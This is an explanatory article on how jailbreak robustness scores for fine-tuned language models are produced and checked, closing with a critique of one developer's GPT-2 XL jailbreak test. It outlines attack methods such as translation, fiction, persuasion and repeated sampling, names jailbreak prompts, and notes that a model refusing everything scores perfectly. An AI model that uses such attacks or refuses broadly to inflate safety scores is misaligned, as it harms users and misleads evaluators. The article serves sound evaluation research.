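# The reliability of developers' own robustness scores for fine-tuned language models

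## What a robustness score is and how one is produced

A robustness score measures how often a language model keeps behaving safely when someone tries to make it misbehave. A developer sends the model harmful requests, usually reworded or disguised to slip past its safety training, counts how often the model goes along with them, and publishes a percentage, such as "70% of attacks defended". Both large AI companies and researchers working alone publish such scores. A researcher working alone may have trained the model, chosen the attacks and marked the answers.

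Many of these scores concern fine-tuned models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during a long and expensive round of training to predict text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen dataset so that the model picks up a subject, a tone or a habit. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning has become routine for ordinary users, partly because small open models can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware. Some people fine-tune for safety, for instance on harmful requests paired with refusals. Others want a medical assistant or a model that knows their company's documents, and may make the model less safe in the process, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes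 a training method meant to prevent that loss. Both groups want a score, either to show that safety training worked or to check that training for another purpose did not make the model less safe.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

Official guidance on testing language models mostly does not cover attacks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides testing into three stages: setting the objective and choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The best-practice document from the international network of AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes "red-team" testing, meaning adversarial probing for weaknesses. Developers therefore have little official help with the choices behind a robustness score,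 nearly all of which can change the result.

Producing a robustness score begins with a list of harmful requests. Crude requests, which the model would refuse in almost any wording, raise the defence rate. Requests that are not really harmful lower it, because answering them is not wrong but still counts as a failure. Such requests are common enough to affect scores. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 requests that an earlier study had labelled harmful. The models in the earlier study had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in only one case.

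The developer then needs attacks, which are ways of altering a request so that the model complies. An attacker can translate the request into a language the model has seen little of, wrap it in fiction, argue for it, or run a computer search for a string of characters that defeats the refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight such methods on three open models, using the same 50 requests (a "jailbreak" is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards). Against Vicuna-7B, an older model, translation succeeded on 6% of the requests and persuasion on 100%, as graded by a language model. The methods did not all get the same number of tries, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the attacks. Still, a developer who tested only translation could have published a defence rate of 94% for a model that would have scored 0% on persuasion alone.

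The developer also has to choose the model's system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. A strict prompt tends to raise the defence rate, but the score then measures the model and prompt together, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out. Another setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero the model always picks the most likely next word, and higher values let it pick less likely ones. Fraser and colleagues list safety benchmarks that used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. In their tests, fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7 than at zero, while fine-tuned versions of a Mistral model showed no discernible difference. A low temperature is therefore more likely to raise a defence rate than to lower it, though not for every model.

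Then the developer collects responses, and has to decide how many tries each request gets. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. They also tested the effect of repeated tries by sending Llama 2-7B the 50 requests in their original wording, with no attack, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. The same unaltered requests had produced no successes against that model in the main benchmark. With 100 tries, the language-model grader found at least one success on half of them, though some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A developer who sends each request once will nearly always report a higher defence rate than one who sends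 it many times and counts any success.

The effect of temperature also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. They suggest that a higher temperature moved many requests from practically no chance of success to a small chance, which is hard to detect without repeated tries. A developer who compares temperatures using one try per request can therefore conclude in good faith that temperature makes no difference.

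A grader, either a person or a program, then decides which responses count as successful attacks. The loosest rule counts every response that contains no stock refusal phrase, which lowers the defence rate. A stricter rule counts only responses with harmful content that someone could use. The language-model grader in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, then rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1. Only a score above 0.5 counts as a success, so an answer rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5 and counts as a defence. Graders of every kind also make mistakes, which can shift the robustness score in either direction.

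After that the developer divides:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful outcomes}}{\text{attempts}}$$

$$\text{defence rate} = 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

Suppose a developer sends a model five requests, twice each, and a grader marks three of the ten responses as harmful. The attack success rate is 30% and the defence rate is 70%. But many studies count requests instead of responses, and treat an attack as successful if any response to the request was harmful. By that count, the defence rate is 40% if the three harmful responses came from three different requests, and 60% if two of them came from the same request. Empty responses can also change the score slightly. If one of the seven remaining responses is empty, the defence rate per response is 70% if it counts as a defence, and 67% (six out of nine) if it is dropped.

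The formula does not measure how useful a model is. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would get a perfect safety score. Fine-tuning a model to refuse more is therefore an easy way to raise its defence rate, and only a separate test on harmless requests would show how much less useful the model had become.

The last step is to choose which figure to publish. A developer usually has several, one for each attack and perhaps one for each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), and they can differ widely. Vicuna's defence rate was 94% against the weakest of the eight attacks, zero against the strongest, and 53% on average across all eight. All three figures are correct, but a headline that gives only the average hides the fact that one attack always worked. Adding a few weak attacks to the test would also raise the average without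 any change to the model.

### Three ways to read the percentage

Suppose a developer publishes a robustness score of 70%. On the narrowest reading, this means that seven in ten attempts failed with the exact prompts, settings and grader the developer used. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive statement. It is true if the developer counted properly, even if the test was poor.

Most readers will take the figure as an estimate of how the model behaves on attacks of this kind, including ones the developer did not run. That is an inference from a sample to a population. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a drug trial, where the survival of the enrolled patients matters chiefly as evidence about patients who never enrolled. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and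 "generalized accuracy" on the broader universe of similar ones. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the fact that the test could have contained other questions. Estimating generalized accuracy also requires defining which questions count as similar. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testers write this down as a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the test is meant to represent, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. Without some such definition, "attacks of this kind" could mean almost anything, and it is unclear what the 70% estimates.

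The most ambitious way to read the score is as a forecast of how the model will hold up against a determined attacker. Such an attacker notices which attempts fail, changes the wording and tries again until something works, rather than picking attacks at random from a list. An average over a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide. The result against the strongest attack is a better one, though it can still be far too optimistic if the developer's strongest attack was weak.

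A reader can't tell from a 70% robustness score how often a model will fail when an attacker simply repeats each request. For example, two models might each resist 70% of single tries. The first has a 30% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, while the second always fails on three requests out of ten and never on the other seven. After five independent tries per request, the first model will have failed at least once on about 83% of the requests, and the second still on only 30%.

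Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "evaluative claim" for calling a model "safe" or "robust" based on its score. Such a claim needs a large enough sample and an argument that the measured quantity is the one that matters. A successful attack is simpler to interpret because it proves that the model has a vulnerability, whatever its average score.

### Who runs the test, and who runs it again

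In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place evaluations on a spectrum of independence. A first-party evaluation is done by the developer, a second-party one by a contractor of the developer, and a third-party one by someone independent of the developer. The advantages they list for third-party evaluation include freedom from conflicts of interest and a much larger pool of people who might spot problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts as third-party any assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That could include a colleague from another department or a paid consultant. Longpre and colleagues' stricter definition is more useful for judging a score, since a contractor who hopes for more work has some reason to please the developer. A test is still first-party if the developer borrows an outsider's list of requests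 or a public grading program, because the developer decides on the settings, the number of tries and the figure to print.

Someone can check a robustness score by reproducing it or by replicating it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. A person who runs the developer's grading program on the saved responses and gets 70% again has reproduced the score. This rules out counting errors and confirms the result on those exact prompts. A person who writes new requests of the same kind, or retrains the model from the published recipe, and finds a defence rate close to 70% has replicated the score. This is evidence about attacks or models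 beyond those in the original test.

Computer scientists draw the line slightly differently, according to who built the materials. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, defines a result as reproduced when an independent group obtains it with the original materials, and as replicated when the group obtains it with materials it developed entirely on its own. A developer who reruns their own test and gets the same number has shown only what ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls repeatability. Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, so older papers need careful reading.

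## Who checks the scores of small projects

For most small projects, probably nobody reruns the robustness test. When a researcher working alone publishes a score for a fine-tuned model, forum readers may comment on it, as may peer reviewers if there is a paper, but both groups mostly rely on the write-up. People with the time and computing power to attack models themselves tend to choose well-known ones. Government institutes and paid auditors concentrate on large developers.

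### Readers and reviewers

Small projects often appear first on a forum or a blog, where anyone can comment. Readers can find faults in a write-up without running the model. For example, a defence rate of 71% from 20 attempts is impossible, because each attempt is worth five percentage points. Readers can also ask why the author never tested the original model before fine-tuning it, or point out that a quoted "refusal" answers the request. If the author has released the weights, someone may download them and try a few attacks, but a few hand-picked attacks can't replace the published figure. Any one-person project can get this kind of check, but nobody is obliged to provide it.

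Peer reviewers judge a paper's method and conclusions, but machine-learning conferences don't normally expect them to run the code or retrain the model. A reviewer may therefore notice that the attacks were too narrow, but will usually miss a bug in the grading program. A researcher working alone can submit a paper, but many small projects never do, and a preprint may not have been peer reviewed. An author can also update the model after a conference accepts the paper, so that the reviewed score is for an older version.

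Some conferences have a separate check for code and data. ACM awards badges to papers whose results have been reproduced or replicated. It also awards one for materials that are publicly available and another for materials that work, but neither of these means that anyone else has obtained the results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge invites volunteers to pick a published paper and try to reproduce its central claims. Programmes like these re-run experiments, but they start from papers, usually ones that a conference or journal has accepted, so they are unlikely to check a score that exists only in a forum post or on a download page.

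### Leaderboards and hosting sites

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same benchmark. Some maintainers run every model themselves, which gives an independent result on a fixed set of questions, while others publish the scores that developers send in. A one-person project can often get onto either kind of leaderboard if one exists for what the project measured.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, collects benchmark scores from developers and users. It launched its current system in February 2026, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Hugging Face's announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), says one reason was that papers, evaluation platforms and model cards (the pages where developers describe their models) were reporting different results. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*,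 a developer adds a score by placing a small file alongside the model. The file must name the benchmark, the task and the score, but a link to evidence such as logs is optional. Other people can propose a score for the same model through a pull request, which is a suggested change to the model's files. Hugging Face does not have to re-run the test in either case.

Most robustness scores from small projects would not qualify for this system, because each score has to belong to a registered benchmark on Hugging Face's list of allowed benchmarks. The examples in Hugging Face's instructions test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A researcher who wrote their own set of 50 attack prompts has no registered benchmark to name, so they report the score in the text of the model card, where they can write anything.

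A "verified" label on a score doesn't always mean that someone other than the model's developer ran the test. On Hugging Face, the verified badge means that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source testing framework. That makes it much harder to post an invented number. Hugging Face describes the matching entry in its leaderboard data as "whether the result has been independently verified", but the listed condition for the badge doesn't require anyone other than the model's author to start the run. "Verified" has a weaker meaning on Evaluation Cards, a site from a coalition of evaluation researchers called EvalEval. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that a result gets the checkmark when an organisation submits it through its own account. The checkmark confirms who submitted the result, but the model's developer may still have done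 all the testing.

An outsider's score can also disappear from a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a community score is visible while its pull request is open, and the model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the request. A page that shows only good scores may therefore have once included a bad one. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard if they dispute its results.

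### Academic re-testers

Academic researchers are the most likely to retest a model properly. They can write new attacks, run them on a model they didn't build and publish the results. But they mostly choose models that other people already use or study, because readers care about those results and can compare them with earlier ones. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues attacked Vicuna and Llama 2, and Chouldechova and colleagues also used Llama 2. A test of Llama 2 is of limited help in judging a fine-tuned version of it.

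*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 were entirely first-party, and 20 contained a developer's results for its own model alongside results for other companies' models. Reuel and colleagues scored the reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and sensitive content such as hate speech. A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to interpret the result. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

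First-party reports averaged 0.77 on this scale, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose sources. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was nearly certain to cover it in some detail. They included a developer's release report whether or not it mentioned bias. The scale also measures how much a source discloses, so a badly designed test can get a 3 if its author describes it fully.

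The survey provides little direct evidence about small projects. Resistance to attacks isn't one of its seven topics, although sensitive content comes close. Reuel and colleagues included general chat versions made by the original developer, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, but left out models fine-tuned for particular uses, so a hobbyist's medical version of the same model would be excluded. Among the models they covered, American ones received the most outside testing, followed by Chinese ones, and they attribute this pattern mainly to popularity. They acknowledge that their own selection favoured visible models, but believe the pattern is real. If lesser-known foundation models get few outside tests, a fine-tuned model from one person is likely to get even fewer.

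A willing tester also needs access to the model and money to run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who decided what to test in twelve African evaluation projects, and who controlled the computers, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for these resources never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues count a grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but count free computing credits only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. The sample is small and includes only projects that left enough of a public record to study, so it may miss evaluations that ended early for lack of money.

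These obstacles are smaller for a small open model. Anyone can download the weights, and many such models run on a single graphics card, so a re-test may take little more than a few days of someone's time. People lack a reason, though, to spend those days on a little-known model. But if the author fine-tuned a company's model through its online service and released no weights, a stranger can test the fine-tuned model only if the author, and perhaps the company, gives access.

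Outside testers can also risk legal threats or loss of access for probing models. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on these risks but leave legal protection out of their framework. The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends one for third-party evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would make the protection conditional on following established best practices, so that it doesn't excuse careless testing.

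A tester who runs downloaded weights at home has no account to lose, though the model's licence may restrict how they use it. Some material is also illegal to possess or share whatever the tester's intent, most clearly child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 AI flaw-reporting systems they surveyed gave guidance on it.

### Government institutes and paid auditors

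Government AI institutes run their own tests and don't need to rely on a developer's figures, but their capacity is limited and varies between them. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by the international network of these institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, while Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya's institute running a model itself. If a national institute can take part in a test without running the models, a researcher working alone has little hope of getting an institute to re-run a private list of attacks.

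The main proposals for AI auditing concern the largest developers, though auditors could in principle examine anyone who hired them. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They count a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would choose their own measures and examine the whole company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level.

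Much of the argument for outside auditors rests on confidentiality. Large companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, so outsiders need someone trustworthy to check those details. A one-person project with an open model usually has no such secrets. Its author can publish the weights, the test prompts (or share them privately if they are dangerous), the responses and the grading program. Any competent stranger can then do much of an auditor's work.

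Illinois law follows the same pattern. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it requires audits only of frontier model developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

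A typical small project falls far short of both thresholds. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

By this estimate, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes less than 1% of the computation needed to reach the threshold. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, although analysts project more than 200 by 2030. The Act counts fine-tuning toward the same total as the original training, so a person who fine-tuned a very large open model might arguably exceed the computing threshold. The revenue threshold would still exempt that person from the audit.

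An audit under the Act wouldn't necessarily test a robustness score, even at a large company. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its published safety framework and its disclosure duties. The company must hand over whatever materials the auditor reasonably needs, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any of the company's tests, so a company could pass its yearly audit even if no outsider had attacked the model.

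Other audit rules also don't cover small research projects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that California has since adopted a law requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. That requirement applies to operators of a service, so it doesn't cover a researcher who only releases weights.

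Congress could still change the Illinois rule. As of November 29, 2026, it had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing. However, one of its sponsors called in a November summary for letting more protective state laws stand.

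### Whether small projects need audits

There are good reasons not to require audits of small projects. A small model that is easy to attack usually adds little danger, because people who want a model that refuses nothing can already find one or remove the refusals from another. An audit would also cost more than many of these projects spend on everything else. Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could weigh most heavily on smaller developers and on organisations in poorer countries. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports a related complaint from Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who expects the cost of complying with conflicting state laws to hurt startups. Researchers also need to be free to try odd ideas and publish rough results, and many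 would stop publishing scores if every score needed an audit.

But the stakes can rise while the project stays small. Reuel and colleagues note that people choosing a model commonly rely on reported results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a number takes no computing power. Another researcher may copy a defence rate into a comparison table, or a company may build a customer-service assistant on the weights. Someone else may fine-tune the model again and repeat the old score on the new model card, although it no longer applies. Each reuse makes an error in the original score more harmful, and the original caveats are easily lost.

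Thresholds based on revenue or training compute can't address this problem. Bommasani and colleagues mention that a threshold could also be based on the number of users, which would at least cover a small developer whose model became popular. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

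Neither side of this argument makes a strong case for auditing every fine-tuned model. It would be more sensible to expect developers to publish enough for someone else to repeat the test, and to expect anyone relying on a model for something important to re-test it. A company that plans to offer the model to customers has more money than the developer and a better idea of which attacks matter.

### How to find out whether anyone has re-tested a score

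The best place to start is the model's own page. On Hugging Face, the "Community" tab holds discussions and pull requests. Closed requests are worth reading as well as open ones, because the author may have removed a disputed score. If the score appears on a leaderboard, the badges and source link help show who submitted it and whether any logs exist.

A reader can next search for the model's exact name and for papers that cite the original write-up. Many citations only repeat the published number, so the reader has to check whether the citing researchers ran the model themselves. If they used another checkpoint or left out the system prompt, a different score doesn't show that the original score was wrong. People who fine-tune the model further sometimes test it first for comparison, and their model cards can contain the only outside result.

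Public databases of AI flaws and incidents are also worth a quick search. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, eight accept reports about any AI system and four only about one company's products. But many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting options existed, so someone who broke a small model may have told only its author. It therefore makes sense to ask the author whether anyone else has run the test and what they found.

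The search will often turn up nothing, and how much that means depends on how likely anyone was to re-test the model. Suppose outsiders re-test a popular model with a probability of 90% and an obscure one with a probability of 2%. Suppose they then publish 80% of the time if the original score was badly wrong, but only 30% of the time if it holds up, since a failed claim makes a more interesting paper. Under these hypothetical numbers, finding nothing is much stronger evidence for a popular model's score than for an obscure one's.

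For the popular model, the chance of finding no published re-test is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$ if the score is wrong and $1 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 73\%$ if it is right. A reader who started at even odds and finds none should put the chance that the score is right at about 72%. For the obscure model, the chance of finding none is 98.4% if the score is wrong and 99.4% if it is right, so the same reader ends up barely above 50%. The lack of a published re-test is therefore almost no evidence for or against an obscure model's score.

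## A published score read line by line

When nobody has re-tested a model, a reader has to judge its score mostly from the developer's own write-up. Miguel de Guzman, who posts his experiments on the forum LessWrong, published one such write-up in February 2024, *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks*. His headline result was that a small fine-tuned model withstood 67.8% of 1,500 jailbreak attempts. A reader can't tell from the report exactly what the 67.8% means, although de Guzman shared a lot for a one-person project and was frank about what he didn't understand.

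De Guzman started from GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It continues whatever text a user types and was not trained to refuse requests. He fine-tuned it on ten small datasets, one after another, a method he calls Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM). "Morphology" is his word for a pattern of language that a dataset repeats many times with variations. The first dataset contains stories about an AI that turns evil, and in the second the same AI learns to control its evil side. The next five contain stories partly inspired by the psychologist Carl Jung. The last three contain questions and answers in which a character named "Aligned AI" replies ethically and turns down strange or ambiguous questions.

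Each round of training changes all the weights and starts from the model that the previous round produced. If $Y_0$ is GPT-2 XL, $X_i$ is the dataset for round $i$ and $C_i$ is that round of training, then

$$Y_i = C_i(Y_{i-1}, X_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10$$

and $Y_{10}$ is the finished model, GPT2XL_RLLMv3. Despite the method's name, de Guzman describes no rewards, which are what normally distinguish reinforcement learning from other training. His later restatement of the method, *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* (2025), describes each round as fine-tuning.

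He then used three popular jailbreak prompts to ask the model to play a character with no rules. He collected 500 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.70, and later tried one of the prompts with a different ending.

| Prompt | Defended | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| BetterDAN | 344 of 500 | 68.8% |
| AI Machiavelli | 335 of 500 | 67.0% |
| Oppo | 338 of 500 | 67.6% |
| All three | 1,017 of 1,500 | 67.8% |
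| Oppo, reworded | no count given | 33.4% |

The percentages match the counts. The 33.4% figure would fit 167 responses out of 500, but it can't have come from 200 responses, the number he used in later tests.

### What de Guzman disclosed

De Guzman linked to the datasets, the training code, a checkpoint for each of the ten rounds, and a web page where anyone could try the finished model. He printed the three prompts in full, listed his training settings, and linked to all 500 responses that the original GPT-2 XL gave to the BetterDAN prompt. He also showed examples of successful attacks on his own model.

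He included results that weaken his case. The 33.4% is in both the summary and the limitations section, where he adds that the model also became easier to break when he shortened or lengthened a plain question with no jailbreak around it. He also wrote, "I do not know why it made GPT2XL resilient to jailbreak attacks."

The settings list three values for weight decay, which limits how large the weights can grow, and one applies to the "first 23 runs", although this model had only ten rounds of training. De Guzman explains in a follow-up post, *Can RLLMv3′s ability to defend against jailbreaks be attributed to datasets containing...*, that he had trained an earlier model on 24 datasets, so he may have copied the line from that model's write-up. The linked code should show which value he used.

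The report also mentions "a 79.8% improvement" on GPT-2 XL without explaining the calculation. This may refer to asking the model, without a jailbreak, whether it will kill humans. According to the follow-up post, the fine-tuned model defended 96.6% of the time on that question. If the improvement is in percentage points, the original model would have scored 16.8%, but this is a guess, and de Guzman gives no such figure.

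### What a reader can't find

All three prompts end with the same question, whether the model will kill humans. This is the test's biggest weakness, and only someone who reads the prompts to the end will see it. The test therefore covers one question in three versions, with 500 samples of each. The question is also about the model's intentions, so a bad answer gives the user no harmful information. Most robustness tests instead measure whether a model will help a person do harm.

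The three rates may be similar because the same question was used each time. That explains the similarity at least as well as a general defence against different kinds of attack, which is the interpretation in commentary on de Guzman's website. When de Guzman kept the Oppo wrapping but asked the model to say something offensive instead, the defence rate fell by half.

The headline result is less flattering when compared with the result for the plain question. The model failed 3.4% of the time without a jailbreak and about 32% of the time with one, so the jailbreaks made failure more than nine times as common.

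All three prompts also mention "Aligned AI", the character from the training data. That name could cue the model to give the answers it learned in training, and an ordinary attacker would have no reason to include it. But two of the prompts also supply the opening words of a harmful reply, which makes the test harder. Finding out which effect is larger would require rerunning the prompts without the name.

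The report contains no grading rule. De Guzman apparently read the responses himself, since he writes in a footnote that he felt sick after reviewing more than 3,000 of them, and he mentions no second grader. Some responses are hard to classify. In his follow-up post, he printed a reply to the reworded Oppo prompt in which the model promises to be offensive to everyone, then says it wants a society where people can communicate safely and respectfully. One grader might count that as a successful attack and another as a defence.

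A response can also count as a defence when the model fails to follow the prompt. BetterDAN asks for two labelled answers, one normal and one in character. The follow-up also includes the fine-tuned model's reply at almost zero temperature, which is a single unlabelled refusal. The reply is harmless, but a small model might ignore the role-play because the instructions are too complicated for it. A larger model that understood them could therefore be easier to trick.

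De Guzman doesn't say how many models he trained before choosing this one to report. A page from his Hugging Face account, migueldeguzmandev's *GPT2XL_RLLMv7*, lists versions numbered up to 20 and a collection named "Failed RLLM training". A newer page, *GPT2XL_RLLMv17*, no longer lists that collection, though he may have removed it only to tidy up. Another page, *RLLMv3.2 3*, mentions a variant with one dataset swapped that "failed at jailbreaks". Many of these versions came after the February report, and the failed variant may have too, so they don't show that he picked the best of many attempts. A reader would still want to know the number of runs, because the best of several models will usually score higher than a new model trained with the same recipe.

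There is little evidence of how useful the model remained. De Guzman tested it on 35 questions and printed some sample answers. In the follow-up post, the model's entire reply to a question about income inequality is a thank-you and "Glad to be of service." He also tried to run MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, but stopped when he learned the run would take his laptop an estimated 58 days.

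### Stronger claims from the same numbers

In the original report, de Guzman concludes that RLLM is "worth exploring further". His website now carries commentary on his LessWrong posts, written about him in the third person, that makes much stronger claims. The page on this experiment gives the original GPT-2 XL's defence rate as approximately 0% and calls the 67.8% "entirely attributable to RLLM training". The index page, *Research*, calls the test the "flagship experiment" and claims that the model outperforms leading models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard safety method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

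The first claim is reasonable in that the original and fine-tuned models differ only in their training, so the training must explain any real difference between their scores. But readers can't tell how large the difference is without the original model's score, and the February report gives no count for that model. Anyone could get a count for BetterDAN by grading the 500 published responses under the same rule used for the fine-tuned model's responses.

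The phrase also suggests that the special sequence of stories produced the score. To show this, de Guzman would need controls, meaning other copies of GPT-2 XL with different training. He could fine-tune one copy on the same amount of ordinary text and another on only the last three datasets, where "Aligned AI" answers questions. If the question-and-answer copy also defended about 68% of the time, the stories would have added nothing to the score. Such controls would take one person a long time to train. De Guzman reported that his earlier model with 24 datasets took about 1,023 hours, and at that pace ten datasets would take nearly 18 days.

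Another commentary page, *The Question That Changes Everything*, goes further and calls the first two sets of stories "causally responsible" for the defence. This claim rests on a comparison of two models trained in different orders, in which the model trained on those stories later defended less often. Because both models were trained on the stories, the comparison can't show how a model would have done without them. *The Urgency That Shaped the Method*, on the same website, is more careful. It says that nobody can yet attribute particular behaviours to particular datasets and calls for ablation studies, which retrain a model with one part left out.

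The ranking above RLHF has the weakest support. De Guzman showed jailbreaks working on ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini-Pro, Llama-2-70B and other models of the time, but only as examples, without failure rates. If a single successful jailbreak counts as a model failing against a prompt, then his own model failed against all three prompts, with 483 failures in total. A fair comparison would need the same prompts, number of tries, settings and grader for each model.

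ChatGPT and GPT-2 XL differ in size and in almost everything else, so comparing the training methods would require training copies of the same starting model with RLLM and with RLHF, then attacking both. The limited evidence from elsewhere instead favors RLHF. *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* (Reddy, 2025) reported that models aligned by simple fine-tuning were much easier to jailbreak than models trained with methods such as RLHF.

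### How readers responded

Public comments on the February report were mostly about theory. One reader argued that jailbreaks reverse a chatbot's helpful persona without undoing its training, citing the reader's own tests in which jailbroken GPT-3 and GPT-4 still couldn't write a poem without rhymes. The same reader warned against drawing conclusions about RLHF from GPT-2, which had been too weak for that method to work well. De Guzman promised to bear this in mind but said his experiments suggested that GPT-2 XL was smarter than most people thought. The comments did not test the 67.8% figure, because the reader's experiments were on other models and nobody in the exchange tried to attack the fine-tuned model or regrade its responses.

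A reader of the 2025 restatement called it "way overhyped" and said that this kind of fine-tuning didn't address the open problems in teaching human values to AI. De Guzman agreed that it was full of hype and added that he wasn't certain his method worked. He was more modest here than on his website, but the discussion was again about what the method could achieve, not whether the score was right.

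Web searches for the model, the method and de Guzman's name found only his own pages and no independent re-test, though they could have missed a paper that mentions the model only in passing. He originally wanted an alignment method that at least 10,000 researchers could replicate.

In *RLLMv10 experiment*, De Guzman retrained the model himself, adding 167 stories to the 500 in the first dataset, and tested the new model 200 times on each of two prompts. It defended against BetterDAN 67.5% of the time and against the reworded Oppo prompt 57.5% of the time. The first figure is close to the original 68.8%, which is mildly reassuring, but the same developer trained both models and presumably graded both sets of responses. He also wrote that he was now using jailbreak tests to guide his training, so later scores on the same prompts may be high partly because he trained with those prompts in mind.

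### A disclosure checklist

The gaps in this report are common enough to be worth looking for in others. The table lists what a developer should publish alongside any robustness score and how well de Guzman's report covers each item.

| What to publish | In de Guzman's report |
|---|---|
| The exact model and checkpoint | Yes, with all ten checkpoints |
| Training data, code and settings | Yes, though the written settings conflict |
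| The full prompts and any changes to them | Full prompts, but no list of changes |
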